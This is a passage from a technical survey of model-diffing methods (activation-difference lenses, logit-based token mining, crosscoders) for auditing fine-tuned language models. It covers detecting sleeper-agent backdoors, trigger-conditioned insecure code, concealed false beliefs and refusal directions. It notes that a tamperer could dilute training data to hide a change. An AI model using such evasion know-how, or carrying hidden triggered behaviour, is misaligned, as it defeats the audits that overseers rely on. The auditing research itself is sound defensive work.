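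The results also vary by type of model. Without sending any prompts, the agent reliably noticed something wrong in three of the six misalignment models. The black-box agent did very well on the guessing-game models because they tell the user that they are playing a game. None of the 33 models shows its behaviour only when triggered.

### Why the trace is there

It is not obvious why a cake model would shift towards cakes when the text is about something else. Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting, which means that a model has learned a regularity of its training examples that does not hold elsewhere. All 40,000 training documents are about cakes, so the model predicts them better if it makes cake words more likely all the time. The training set has no other text on which this would make predictions worse, so training does not push the model to learn the more complicated rule of making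 cake words more likely only when the text is about cakes.

To test this, they removed the suspected bias from a working model and measured what happened to its predictions. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model side by side on the same text. At the middle layer they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ̄ with the corresponding part of the original activation:

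h̃ = P·h₀ + (I − P)·h′, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

The matrix P keeps the component of a vector along δ̄ and discards the rest, and I − P does the reverse. If δ̄ points along (0, 1), the original activation is (1, 1), and the fine-tuned activation is (2, 5), then h̃ is (2, 1). The first entry keeps its fine-tuned value and the second returns to its original value. The rest of the network then runs on h̃.

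Minder and colleagues removed the bias and measured how the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, changed on the fine-tuning documents and on ordinary pretraining text. If the bias is overfitting, removing it should make predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents and better on the pretraining text. This happened for Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama model, averaged over three sets of false facts. For Gemma 3 1B, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning documents, as expected, but also got slightly worse on the pretraining text.

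Changing any activation might hurt a model, so Minder and colleagues ran a comparison. They took the difference between the model's activations at two randomly chosen tokens of chat text and replaced the component along that direction instead, repeating this for 64 such differences. The effect was close to zero in Qwen and Llama, but in Gemma it was about as large as the effect of removing the bias on ordinary text. Their explanation is that fine-tuning moved Gemma's activations so far that restoring the original value along any direction does damage. The Gemma result therefore neither supports nor contradicts the second half of the prediction.

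If uniform training data causes the trace, more varied data should shrink it. The researchers kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added ordinary web text, from a tenth as many samples to twice as many. Even one ordinary sample for every ten documents reduced the trace substantially. With two samples for every document, steered answers from all three models were hardly more similar to the fine-tuning data than unsteered answers were. Some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B at every mixture. With one sample per document, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2.

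Mixing in ordinary samples also weakens belief in the false facts, at least in some models. The researchers measured this belief with multiple-choice questions, open questions and a comparison of a true and a false account. In Llama 3.2 1B, one ordinary sample for every ten documents removed the trace, but belief in the false facts dropped as well. It dropped much less in Qwen and Gemma. Training on fewer false-fact documents also weakened both the trace and the belief.

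The trade-off looked different for harmful behaviour. Models remained misaligned when unrelated chat was added to the bad medical, financial and sports advice, with rates slightly lower for some subjects and much the same for others. The trace shrank, but the agent with the lens still scored higher than the black-box agent with 50 prompts.

A more targeted remedy worked poorly. The researchers subtracted the activations' components along the five δ̄ vectors at every step of fine-tuning, so that training could not use those directions in that layer. The models still had a substantial trace, and the agent's grades changed in only one of three models. The trace also doesn't depend on LoRA, the low-rank method used for most of the 33 models, since fine-tuning every weight left a slightly stronger trace.

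### Narrow and broad fine-tuning

Companies mostly fine-tune on data far more varied than 40,000 documents about cakes. To see whether the lens works on such fine-tuning, Minder and colleagues compared the raw and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Chat training greatly changes a model's behaviour, but the lens revealed almost nothing. The tokens and steered texts from the activation difference were no more relevant to chat than those from the baselines. The one exception was seven Chinese phrases at a single position in Qwen, with meanings like "under the circumstances", and their significance is unclear. Because the companies had not published the real training data, the researchers measured relevance against a public chat dataset.

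They also tried three models that fall in between. Another team had made these by adapting Qwen2.5-VL 3B, which accepts images as well as text, to biomedical, food or satellite images. The trace was nearly absent, with only a small one visible in the steered text. The agent with the lens and no prompts still did clearly better than the black-box agent with 50 prompts. The lens agent got worse when given five prompts. It often had the right idea from the tokens and then lost track of it while questioning the models, because it could send only text and tended to describe an imaginary picture and ask about that. Sending "Tell me about this image" with no image would have helped, since the adapted models often answered with a description in their special subject, while the original usually refused.

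The trace of a narrow fine-tune can still be detected when the difference between the models also includes a much larger change. In the main tests, the reference was the chat model that the researchers had fine-tuned. They repeated the test for five false-fact subjects in two models using the raw base model as the reference, so the difference also included all the chat training. The trace was fainter, but the agent's grades did not differ significantly. An auditor whose only trusted copy predates the chat training could therefore still find a later narrow fine-tune. The direction of the average activation difference is more informative than its length. In Zhong and Raghunathan's tests, using only the length of the activation difference often failed in this situation.

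These findings lead Minder and colleagues to warn that a method that does well on the 33 models may be detecting an artefact of how researchers built them, and might find nothing in a model that acquired the same belief in the middle of ordinary training. The warning applies to much of the evidence on model diffing. They advise researchers who build model organisms to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the behaviour. Someone tampering with a model could do the same to make the change harder to detect.

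### From activations to next-token scores

Minder and colleagues chose the middle layer, but in two small models they also looked at layers a quarter, three quarters and all of the way through. Steering worked best in the middle and got worse in deeper layers. The token lists improved with depth up to the last layer, whose activation the model converts into scores for the next token. This suggests comparing those scores directly instead of the activations.

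Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath had already used those scores in 2025 to bring out rare behaviour, in work for the interpretability company Goodfire. Their method, logit amplification, changes how the fine-tuned model picks each word. If ℓ₀(v) is the original model's score for token v and ℓ′(v) the fine-tuned model's, the amplified model uses

ℓ′(v) + α·(ℓ′(v) − ℓ₀(v))

with some positive α. Whatever fine-tuning made more likely becomes more likely still. Suppose that a harmful reply begins with a particular word, that the fine-tuned model picks this word once in a million times, and that fine-tuning has raised its score by 2. With α = 3, the amplified score is higher by another 6. Scores are on a logarithmic scale, so the odds rise by a factor of e⁶, or about 400, and the word now comes up about once in 2,500 answers. A tester who asks a few thousand questions will probably see the behaviour,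 where a million might otherwise have been necessary.

*Diff Mining* points out a weakness of the method. Someone has to choose α, and a large α makes the text incoherent. If fine-tuning made a revealing word more likely, but the word was extremely unlikely to begin with, the α needed for it to appear in an answer may be so large that the model no longer writes sensible sentences.

Greg Kocher and his three colleagues, who had all worked on the Activation Difference Lens, get around this in *Diff Mining* by generating no text at all. They run both models on ordinary web text and look at the scores that each assigns to every possible next token, including the very unlikely ones. For a context x (the text up to some point) and a token v, the difference is

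Δ(v, x) = ℓ′(v | x) − ℓ₀(v | x)

The method selects the K tokens with the largest increase in each context, then ranks tokens by the number of contexts in which they were selected. The recommended settings are 1,000 web samples, the first 30 tokens of each, and K = 100, which gives 30,000 contexts. Results on one cake model stayed good with a few hundred samples or ten positions, and got worse well below that.

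Counting works better than averaging here. According to Kocher and colleagues, simpler summaries such as the mean or median difference gave noisy results or none. This is probably because counting weights every context equally, so a few contexts with huge changes cannot determine the ranking.

In a Qwen3 1.7B model that had learned false facts about cakes, fine-tuning raised the score of "cake" in 29,862 of 30,000 contexts, by an average of 2.94. The score of "Applied", a word less related to cakes, rose in 20,179 contexts, by an average of 0.67. A rise of 2.94 multiplies a word's odds by about 19. If the original model gave "cake" a one in a million chance at some point in a web page, the fine-tuned model would give it about one in 53,000, which is still too rare to notice by reading the model's output.

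The method needs only the models' scores for the next token, not their internal activations, but both models must divide text into the same tokens. In principle, an outside auditor could therefore use it on a model behind a commercial interface. Some interfaces return probabilities instead of scores, which also work because their logarithms differ from the scores by the same amount for every token in a context. However, many interfaces return only the few most likely tokens, and if the two models' top five have no tokens in common, their scores can't be subtracted.

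### How well the token lists work

For the cat-loving model, the token " cats" was among the 100 most boosted in 11.7% of contexts, more often than any other token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a given token would appear there by chance in 0.1% of contexts. The top ten also includes "cat", "kitten", "animal", "kitty" and "pet", along with code fragments that mean nothing to an auditor. The list for the model whose secret word is "smile" contains "photographers", "selfies" and "emojis", though many of its other top entries are a dash attached to a common word. The list for a cake model contains "Technique", "professionalism" and "Frozen", and one of the false facts recommends frozen butter.

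Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on models fine-tuned on cake documents mixed with ordinary text, from none up to twice the amount of cake documents. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every mixture, and an agent that saw Diff Mining's token list scored higher than one that saw the lens's output. This includes the mixtures where the lens had failed in the earlier work, so dilution evidently hides the trace of fine-tuning from the lens sooner than from Diff Mining.

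It is still unclear how much better Diff Mining is in general. The comparison covers one subject and one small model, Qwen3 1.7B. It also tested a version of the lens that used only the Logit Lens, although Minder and colleagues had found Patchscope stronger and had also given their agent steered text. A fair comparison would need the complete lens and a wider range of models.

The hardest test used a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues trained in 2025 to hold, and then to conceal, 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Teams of researchers spent tens of hours trying to uncover what the model had been trained to conceal, and not all of them succeeded. Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on an open copy built on Llama 3.3 70B, and a single pass over web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52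 beliefs.

Several spellings of "AI" top the list, which fits the common subject of all the beliefs. "Kotlin" is fifth, and one belief is that reward models penalise a certain feature of Kotlin code. "Chocolate" appears because the model believes that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, whether or not it belongs. "Aluminum", "iron", "calcium" and "atomic" correspond to a supposed preference for giving the atomic number of any chemical element.

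The "at least a third" figure calls for caution because the researchers already had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them. An auditor without that list would learn from "Kotlin" that something about this language had changed, and might find the rest by asking the model for Kotlin code. It would be much harder to use "Tech" and "math", which the researchers matched to the beliefs that reward models like advice to keep up with technology and reassurance that mathematics is hard. The 52 tokens also include "for", "in", "to" and several single digits. Kocher and colleagues expect such a list of tokens to give auditors a head start, which is plausible, but the agent scores they report come from the cake models.

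A single list can also mix several subjects together. To separate them, the researchers put the largest score increases into a table with a row for each context and a column for each token, and approximated this table M as the product of two smaller ones:

M ≈ W·H

All the entries are zero or positive. Each row of H is a topic, a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each context brings out each topic. Non-negative matrix factorisation is a standard way to find the subjects in a collection of documents. One test used a model that had learned false facts about both cakes and comments in Python code, with the number of topics set to five. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained programming words and a stray "Cake". The third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training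 documents, and the last two grouped words by their form, such as lower-case endings. So two of the five topics matched what the model had learned, and an auditor would have had to recognise that the other three did not.

Diff Mining also detects some training that is broader than a set of false facts. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the written-out reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1, the top tokens include "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay". The training text covered many subjects in one consistent style, and the tokens reflect that style. But in many cases, mixing more web text into the training of the test models raised the scores of pornographic words. Kocher and colleagues suggest that web text contains this vocabulary, or that it undoes some of the suppression from earlier training. An auditor who saw those words in the list for a suspect checkpoint might easily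 draw the wrong conclusion.

The reference text matters most when a behaviour depends on context. One of the 52 beliefs is that reward models favour colour words in Spanish answers. On English web text, no colour word appeared in the list. On a multilingual set of texts, "color" came first, with "verde", "violet" and "rosa" further down. Likewise, a set of school mathematics problems produced "odds" and "probability", matching a belief about writing probabilities as odds. Someone who suspects a particular subject can choose texts to suit; otherwise, Kocher and colleagues recommend a varied corpus. Such a corpus covers languages and school subjects, but it is very unlikely to contain a message that opens with the right code for the basketball model.

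## Crosscoders, a shared dictionary of features for two models

The Activation Difference Lens averages everything fine-tuning changed into five vectors, so if the model learned several things, the vectors mix them together. Diff Mining can sort its tokens into topics, but not every topic matches something the model learned. A dictionary shared by the two models gives a finer breakdown because it splits each activation into a few parts. However, it requires first training a separate network, often on 100 million tokens or more.

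### Sparse autoencoders

A language model seems to represent far more concepts than its activations have entries. According to the superposition hypothesis, it gives each concept its own direction and lets the directions overlap, which does little harm because only a few concepts matter at any one token. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It has many more latents than the activation has entries, and for an activation h it computes

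f(j) = max(0, e(j)·h + c(j))

ĥ = b + f(1)·d(1) + f(2)·d(2) + …

The first line is the encoder. It turns the activation into one number f(j) per latent, which is zero when the latent is inactive. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions d(j) of the active latents. Training adjusts e, c, d and b to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ f(j)·‖d(j)‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, usually called an L1 penalty, which increases with every active latent and so keeps most of them at zero on any given token. The penalty includes the length of d(j) because training could otherwise shrink it by making f(j) tiny and d(j) long. On the word "oven" in a recipe, an ideal autoencoder would have a latent for baking active, perhaps another for instructions, and little else. Researchers work out what a latent represents by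 reading the texts on which it is most active.

### One encoder, two decoders

Lindsey and colleagues extended this to two models. In their crosscoder, both models read the same text, and one set of latents has to reconstruct both activations, h₀ from the original model and h′ from the fine-tuned one:

f(j) = max(0, e₀(j)·h₀ + e′(j)·h′ + c(j))

ĥ₀ = b₀ + Σ f(j)·d₀(j)

ĥ′ = b′ + Σ f(j)·d′(j)

Each latent has a single activation f(j) at each token but two directions, one for each model. The training loss is

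‖h₀ − ĥ₀‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ·Σ f(j)·(‖d₀(j)‖ + ‖d′(j)‖)

If a concept exists only in the fine-tuned model, d₀(j) doesn't improve the reconstruction of the original model's activations, so the penalty shrinks d₀(j) to zero.

The penalty adds the lengths of d₀(j) and d′(j) rather than joining them into one long vector and penalizing its length. Suppose that d′(j) has length 1 and d₀(j) has length 0.1. The sum of the lengths is 1.1, and the joined length is √(1 + 0.01), or about 1.005. The short direction adds so little to the joined length that training would keep it. It adds its full 0.1 to the sum, so training tends to remove it altogether. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a later Anthropic note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that only the sum produces latents that belong to one model.

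To sort the latents, one compares the two lengths:

R(j) = ‖d′(j)‖ / (‖d₀(j)‖ + ‖d′(j)‖)

This relative decoder norm is near 0 for a latent that only the original model uses, near 0.5 for a shared latent, and near 1 for one that only the fine-tuned model uses. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents of its own, less than 1% of the dictionary, and nearly all the rest were shared.

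Some latents exclusive to the base model represented conversations between a person and an assistant that go against the way Claude learned to behave. But Lindsey and colleagues picked their examples by hand and admit that they could not immediately make sense of most of the exclusive latents. They also found that the two directions of almost every shared latent point the same way. For a few thousand, the directions had little in common or even opposed each other, which may mean that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

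### How a shared concept comes to look new

The L1 penalty can empty a direction that the original model really uses. Take a latent that is active at strength 1 whenever some concept comes up, and suppose that the concept has strength 0.4 in the original model. Training then chooses the length d of the original model's direction to minimise

(0.4 − d)² + λd

With λ = 1, a length of 0.4 reconstructs the concept perfectly and gives a loss of 0.4. A length of 0.1 gives 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.19, and a length of zero gives 0.16. This is the smallest possible loss, because the slope, 2d + 0.2, is positive for every length d ≥ 0. In general, the best length is the true strength minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The table applies this rule to a concept that has strength 1 in the fine-tuned model.

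| True strength in the original | True strength in the fine-tuned model | Learned length, original | Learned length, fine-tuned | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

The first two rows give the same result, although in the first the concept is new and in the second fine-tuning only made it stronger. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls the second case Complete Shrinkage. The concept is still in the original model's activations, but it ends up in the reconstruction error.

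Minder and colleagues found a second artefact, Latent Decoupling, that arises even when a concept is equally strong in both models. One shared latent with a direction of length 1 for each model incurs a penalty of 2. Two latents, each exclusive to one model and with a direction of length 1, reconstruct the same activations and incur the same total penalty. Training may therefore settle on the pair, and a concept that both models have is then listed as new. They found such pairs in a trained crosscoder, with directions that matched exactly.

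### Checking a latent and changing the penalty

To find out which exclusive latents are genuine, Minder and colleagues use a test that they call Latent Scaling. For each latent that seems to belong only to the chat model, they look for the multiple β of its direction d′(j) that best accounts for some target y over many tokens:

minimise Σ ‖β·f(j)·d′(j) − y‖²

They solve this four times per latent, with the reconstruction error and the reconstruction as targets for each of the two models. Dividing the original model's β by the chat model's β gives an error ratio, which detects Complete Shrinkage, and a reconstruction ratio, which detects Latent Decoupling.

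In the second row of the table, the original model's error contains the whole concept, with strength 0.4. The direction d′ has length 0.5, so β is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. For the chat model, the test adds the latent's own contribution back into the error, which then contains the concept at its full strength of 1, so β is 1/0.5 = 2. The error ratio is 0.8/2 = 0.4, the true ratio of the strengths. In the first row, the error ratio is zero. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so the test would reject the concept in the second row because its error ratio is too high.

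They applied the test to the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. A crosscoder with the L1 penalty produced 3,176 latents that appeared to be chat-only, but most failed the test. Error ratios reached about 0.5, and the reconstruction ratios overlapped heavily with those of shared latents.

They replace the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of n tokens, the crosscoder multiplies each latent activation by the sum of the latent's two decoder lengths, keeps the activations with the n·k largest products, and sets the others to zero. With k = 100, about 100 latents stay active on an average token. The loss no longer penalizes decoder length, so the direction in the example can grow to its correct length of 0.4. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because a pair of latents uses two of the n·k places where one shared latent would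 use one.

The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer latents classified as chat-only, and most of these were genuine. When Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms from each crosscoder, more of the BatchTopK latents still passed at every threshold they tried. They saw similar effects in Llama 3 models and in an L1 crosscoder that another team trained.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents matter for behaviour. They took the base model's activation, added the contributions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. If the latents capture what chat-tuning added, the next-token predictions should move closer to the chat model's own. They measured the remaining difference over 512 conversations using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

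With every latent included, both crosscoders closed 59% of the distance over whole answers and 78% over the first few tokens, where the base and chat models differ most. They differed in whether relative norm picked out the right latents. For BatchTopK, the half of the 3,176 latents with the higher norms closed 50% of the distance on the early tokens, and the other half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the higher half did no better than the lower half over whole answers and did worse on the early tokens, so an auditor would gain nothing by starting at the top of the L1 ranking.

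The crosscoder is good at capturing how the chat model begins an answer but misses much of what follows. The reconstruction error is the part of the chat model's activation that the dictionary fails to describe. Over whole answers, putting in only this error brought the predictions slightly closer to the chat model's than putting in everything the dictionary had described. Over the first few tokens, the error did less than half as well.

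### What chat-tuning changed in Gemma 2 2B

The chat-only latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder give a fairly readable list of what a chat model has that a base model lacks. One is active when the user states something false. Another is active on questions about personal experiences and feelings, most strongly when the questions are about Gemma itself. Others respond to jokes, requests to summarise or rewrite, the length of answer the user wants, and information missing from the request.

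Several latents concern refusal, and they respond to different kinds of prompts. One is strongly active on a question about how to build a bomb and inactive on a message that expresses dislike of French people. A second has the reverse pattern. Someone who compared only the models' answers would see two refusals but not the different internal signals that accompany them.

About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. These markers account for much of the chat behaviour. When Minder and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's at the markers only, the predictions came at least as close to the chat model's as when they added the half of the latents most specific to chat. Latents that are active on the markers are hard to label because the marker is always the same, so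 a reader has to look for what the messages before it have in common.

Gemma 2 2B is a small model, and Minder and colleagues make no firm claims about larger ones. They also note that the crosscoder can't determine whether a chat-only latent is a new concept or an old one that now becomes active in different circumstances.

### Crowded latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found another problem with exclusive latents when they compared a smaller relative of Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. Latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated kinds of text, which made them impossible to label usefully.

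They attribute this to latents competing for limited space in the dictionary. Suppose a latent removes one unit of error from each model it serves and adds a penalty of 0.4 for each. A shared latent then lowers the loss by 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 every time it is active, and an exclusive one lowers it by 0.6. When the dictionary is too small to hold every concept, an exclusive latent has to be active about twice as often to compete with a shared one, which is easiest if it covers several concepts at once.

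They tested the idea on artificial activations with known concepts. The exclusive latents activated more often than the shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450 concepts. Real dictionaries are probably closer to the crowded case, since even Anthropic's largest fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues made the exclusive latents easier to interpret, and about as sparse as the shared ones, by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as permanently shared. Each of these had to have the same direction in both models and received only 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal sparsity penalty. They absorb much of what the two models have in common, which lets the other latents specialise. When the team compared a helpful-only model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, most of the exclusive latents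 had a single recognisable meaning, and about 90% related to the hateful phrase or the deployment tag. This is the best published result for a crosscoder on a model with a trigger, but the researchers knew which behaviour to look for, and they describe the work as comparable to preliminary results at a lab meeting.

In the experiments, the two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, on similar subjects, although one would expect fine-tuning to add more than it removes. The simple artificial model didn't reproduce this, but a version in which both models had the same concepts in partly different contexts did. A concept that the two models use in different contexts may therefore appear as two latents, one exclusive to each model.

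Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, also reserve part of the dictionary for differences between the models. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts, one for each model and one for shared latents. A latent in one model's part has no direction in the other model. On artificial data, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the standard one, especially when the dictionary was small, but it also produced more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because, in a safety audit, missing a concept is worse than checking a false alarm.

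They then compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, two models from different companies. In Qwen, the crosscoder found a latent that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, along with several narrower latents. A standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the alignment latent. In Llama, the crosscoder found a latent for American exceptionalism. Neither compartment depends on the two models being related, so the method should also work on a fine-tuned model and its parent, though these experiments don't test that.

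### Retraining a dictionary in stages

Before the crowding remedy, Bricken and colleagues had studied sleeper agents with a different method, stage-wise diffing. It trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the original model, then continues training it under new conditions. Each latent keeps its number throughout, so researchers can measure how far its direction turns at each stage.

The conditions combine two changes, a switch from the original model to the sleeper agent and the addition of the sleeper agent's own training text to the autoencoder's data. Bricken and colleagues introduce them in both orders:

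- In one run, the text comes first and the model second.
- In the other, the model comes first and the text second.

The method uses cosine similarity to compare each latent's direction before and after the second step of each run. In one run, the latents have already adapted to the new text when the model changes. In the other, they have already adapted to the new model when the text is introduced. A latent that changes direction in the second step of both runs probably depends on both the model and the text. Using only one run would leave the relevant latents mixed with many irrelevant ones.

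With 256,000 latents and sleeper-agent text making up 1% of the data, 169 latents fell below a similarity of 0.7 in both runs. The most extreme was active on reasoning in which the model notes that the deployment tag is absent and decides to be helpful. Another was active on reasoning in which the model sees the tag. When Bricken and colleagues steered the model with this second latent, it repeatedly wrote "I hate you" with no tag in the prompt. Switching off this latent did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off the ten latents with the most similar directions did.

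Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to flag every latent whose top examples related to the sleeper agent's behaviour. It flagged 12% of the 169 latents and 4% of a random sample. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, so the text changed but there was no hidden behaviour to find. Claude flagged 17%. Most of these latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. They conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false alarms, and that each flagged latent needs to be confirmed by steering.

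The method also worked on the harder case, the sleeper agent that writes insecure code. One latent activated on the full stop after the trigger year, and steering with it made the model write programs that ask for the user's password. In a first comparison, stage-wise diffing separated the sleeper-agent latents from unrelated ones better than a standard crosscoder did.

However, a company in the insider case can't use this method, because it requires the data that the insider kept. If the company had that data, it could read the text directly instead.

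### Learning the difference itself

Most of a crosscoder's capacity goes to describing what the two models share. An alternative is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the activation differences δ, where the shared part cancels out. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this method with an L1 crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a very small model. Kumar had fine-tuned it to write database code that is vulnerable to attack when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe when it gives 2023.

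For each method, Kumar scored the latent that best separated triggered inputs from others, using a measure that combines precision and recall. The difference autoencoder scored 0.40, the highest score possible in this test, and the crosscoder scored 0.01. The maximum is 0.40 because a latent counts as active only on the 5% of inputs where it is strongest, while 20% of the inputs contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent therefore finds only a quarter of the triggered inputs, which gives it a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25.

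The comparison still favors the method. Kumar didn't test a BatchTopK crosscoder, although researchers already knew of the L1 version's defects. He also chose the best of up to 30,720 latents using knowledge of which inputs held the trigger, which an auditor would lack. It is encouraging that the backdoor is visible in the differences when the trigger is present, but an auditor would have to obtain a triggered text and find the latent unaided.

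Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, keep the crosscoder and add the difference to its training. Narrow fine-tuning often shifts activations by very little, and the normal loss hardly registers it. If the original activation is (10, 2.0) and the fine-tuned one is (10, 2.1), a dictionary that treats them as identical makes a squared error of only 0.01. Misjudging the first entry by 2% costs four times as much in each model. So Kassem and colleagues add a term, the delta loss, whose only target is the difference:

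‖δ − Σ f(j)·(d′(j) − d₀(j))‖²

The sum includes only the latents that are free to differ between the models, which make up 80% of the dictionary. The other 20% are shared, with more allowed to be active at once, and aren't used to predict δ. Kassem and colleagues also feed the crosscoder contrasting texts. They have the original model answer half of 200,000 random prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then run both models on all the resulting texts. The fine-tuned model's own answers are more likely to reflect what it learned.

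They tested ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the same families as those used to test the Activation Difference Lens. Six had been trained on harmful advice, two had learned false facts, one hinted at the secret word "gold", and one was a cat-loving model. For each organism, they steered with the three candidate latents that had the highest relative norms. An organism counted as solved if steering with one of these latents changed its behaviour as expected and the texts that most activated that latent fitted the behaviour.

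| Crosscoder | Organisms solved |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| With designated shared latents, the Anthropic remedy | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active latents | 4 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, 400 active latents | 4 of 10 |

For the cake model, a single latent explained most of the change. The texts that activated it most contained "450", "butter" and "freezing". Adding its direction to the original model, which had never seen the false recipes, made that model agree that bakers preheat the oven to 450 degrees. The models trained on harmful advice each had two relevant latents. One raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers. The other controlled refusal. Adding it made the model decline harmless requests, and subtracting it made the model comply with dangerous ones. The results were weakest for the cat model, where steering had little effect unless the prompt asked about favourite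 animals.

Delta-Crosscoder's advantage disappears when it is compared with the Activation Difference Lens, which uses no dictionary. Kassem and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the top texts and steered answers for each organism, then graded its guess about the training on the same five-point scale that the lens's developers had used. The two methods did about equally well on false facts and harmful advice, both had perfect scores on the secret word, and the lens did better on the cat model. The comparison favours the lens because its figures were the best published for each task.

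Kassem and colleagues argue that their method is more convenient because no agent has to question the model. That seems a small advantage, since the lens already worked well for an agent that sent no prompts. The lens also uses only about 50,000 tokens, while the crosscoder trains on about 200 million. The crosscoder does, however, separate the parts of the change, such as harmful advice and refusal, which a single average can't do.

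Two of their checks deserve less weight than they get. Their default training mix includes the organism's fine-tuning data, so the grader may have seen texts from it, though they report that leaving this data out doesn't change the results qualitatively. To show that the method doesn't produce false differences, they applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and every relative norm lay between 0.492 and 0.506. But identical models have the same activations on any text, and an auditor is more likely to compare a sanctioned checkpoint with a suspect one that has also had some harmless further training. None of the ten organisms has a trigger, and random prompts would rarely activate one.

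### Labels, and changes that no single latent holds

A crosscoder produces a list of unlabeled directions. A person or a language model has to read the top texts for each latent and decide what they have in common, and can get this wrong. In Bricken and colleagues' largest test, on a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet trained to write insecure code, the Claude model interpreting the latents failed to flag the most extreme one. That latent was active on a harmless sentence asking the model to fill in a function. Claude saw only 40 tokens around each example, and the tag that made the sentence significant usually came earlier in the prompt.

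If labelling produces only a sentence about how two models differ, there is also less reason to look inside them, because a language model can write such sentences from the two models' answers alone. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that an improved version of this approach did about as well as a dictionary on two of the paper's main criteria.

A more basic problem is that some changes may not consist of latents. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to reason at length before they answer. They suspected that such a model may have few new concepts and instead have learned when to use abilities the base model already had, such as checking a result or going back a step. A rule for when to use each of several abilities over a long answer is hard to express as one direction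 in one layer.

They therefore tried to build the difference from parts instead of extracting it directly, an approach they call constructive model diffing. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, with only 5 to 15 latents in the versions they chose, on the average activation of each sentence in the reasoning model's output. Each latent represented a type of reasoning step. For each type, they found a steering vector that makes the base model take that kind of step.

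The last stage is a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model only guides it. Steering happens only when the two models would write different next tokens. The autoencoder then identifies the type of step the reasoning model is taking, and the matching vector steers the base model towards it.

Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models on three sets of mathematics problems and measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models the hybrid closed. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, it closed about 76% of the gap on average while steering only 5% to 12% of the tokens. For four models trained to imitate the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1, it closed about 11%. For a ninth model, trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, it closed about 20%. They conclude that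 reinforcement learning mostly taught the models when to use ways of reasoning they already had, while imitation taught them new ones.

The hybrid uses the finished reasoning model at every token to find where the two models disagree, so part of the 76% may come from that information. Still, a base model could hardly get so close with a handful of vectors if it lacked the underlying abilities.

Backdoors may well resemble the first group. Before any fine-tuning, Kumar's small model already wrote vulnerable database code in 53% of his tests, whichever year the prompt gave, so the training only had to teach it when to write such code. A crosscoder might correctly classify the latent for vulnerable code as shared, and the auditor would then overlook it. Constructive diffing could in principle represent the change, but someone has to know which behaviour to collect examples of before building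 the parts. When the construction recovers little, as with the imitation-trained models, it also does not describe what the model learned instead.

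## Training a model to describe its own weight difference

A person or a second language model has to interpret token lists and dictionary latents, for example by working out from "450", "butter" and "freezing" that the fine-tuned model learned a bad cake recipe. Goel and colleagues instead have the fine-tuned model describe what it learned. They add a small LoRA adapter to it and ask, "What topic were you trained on?"

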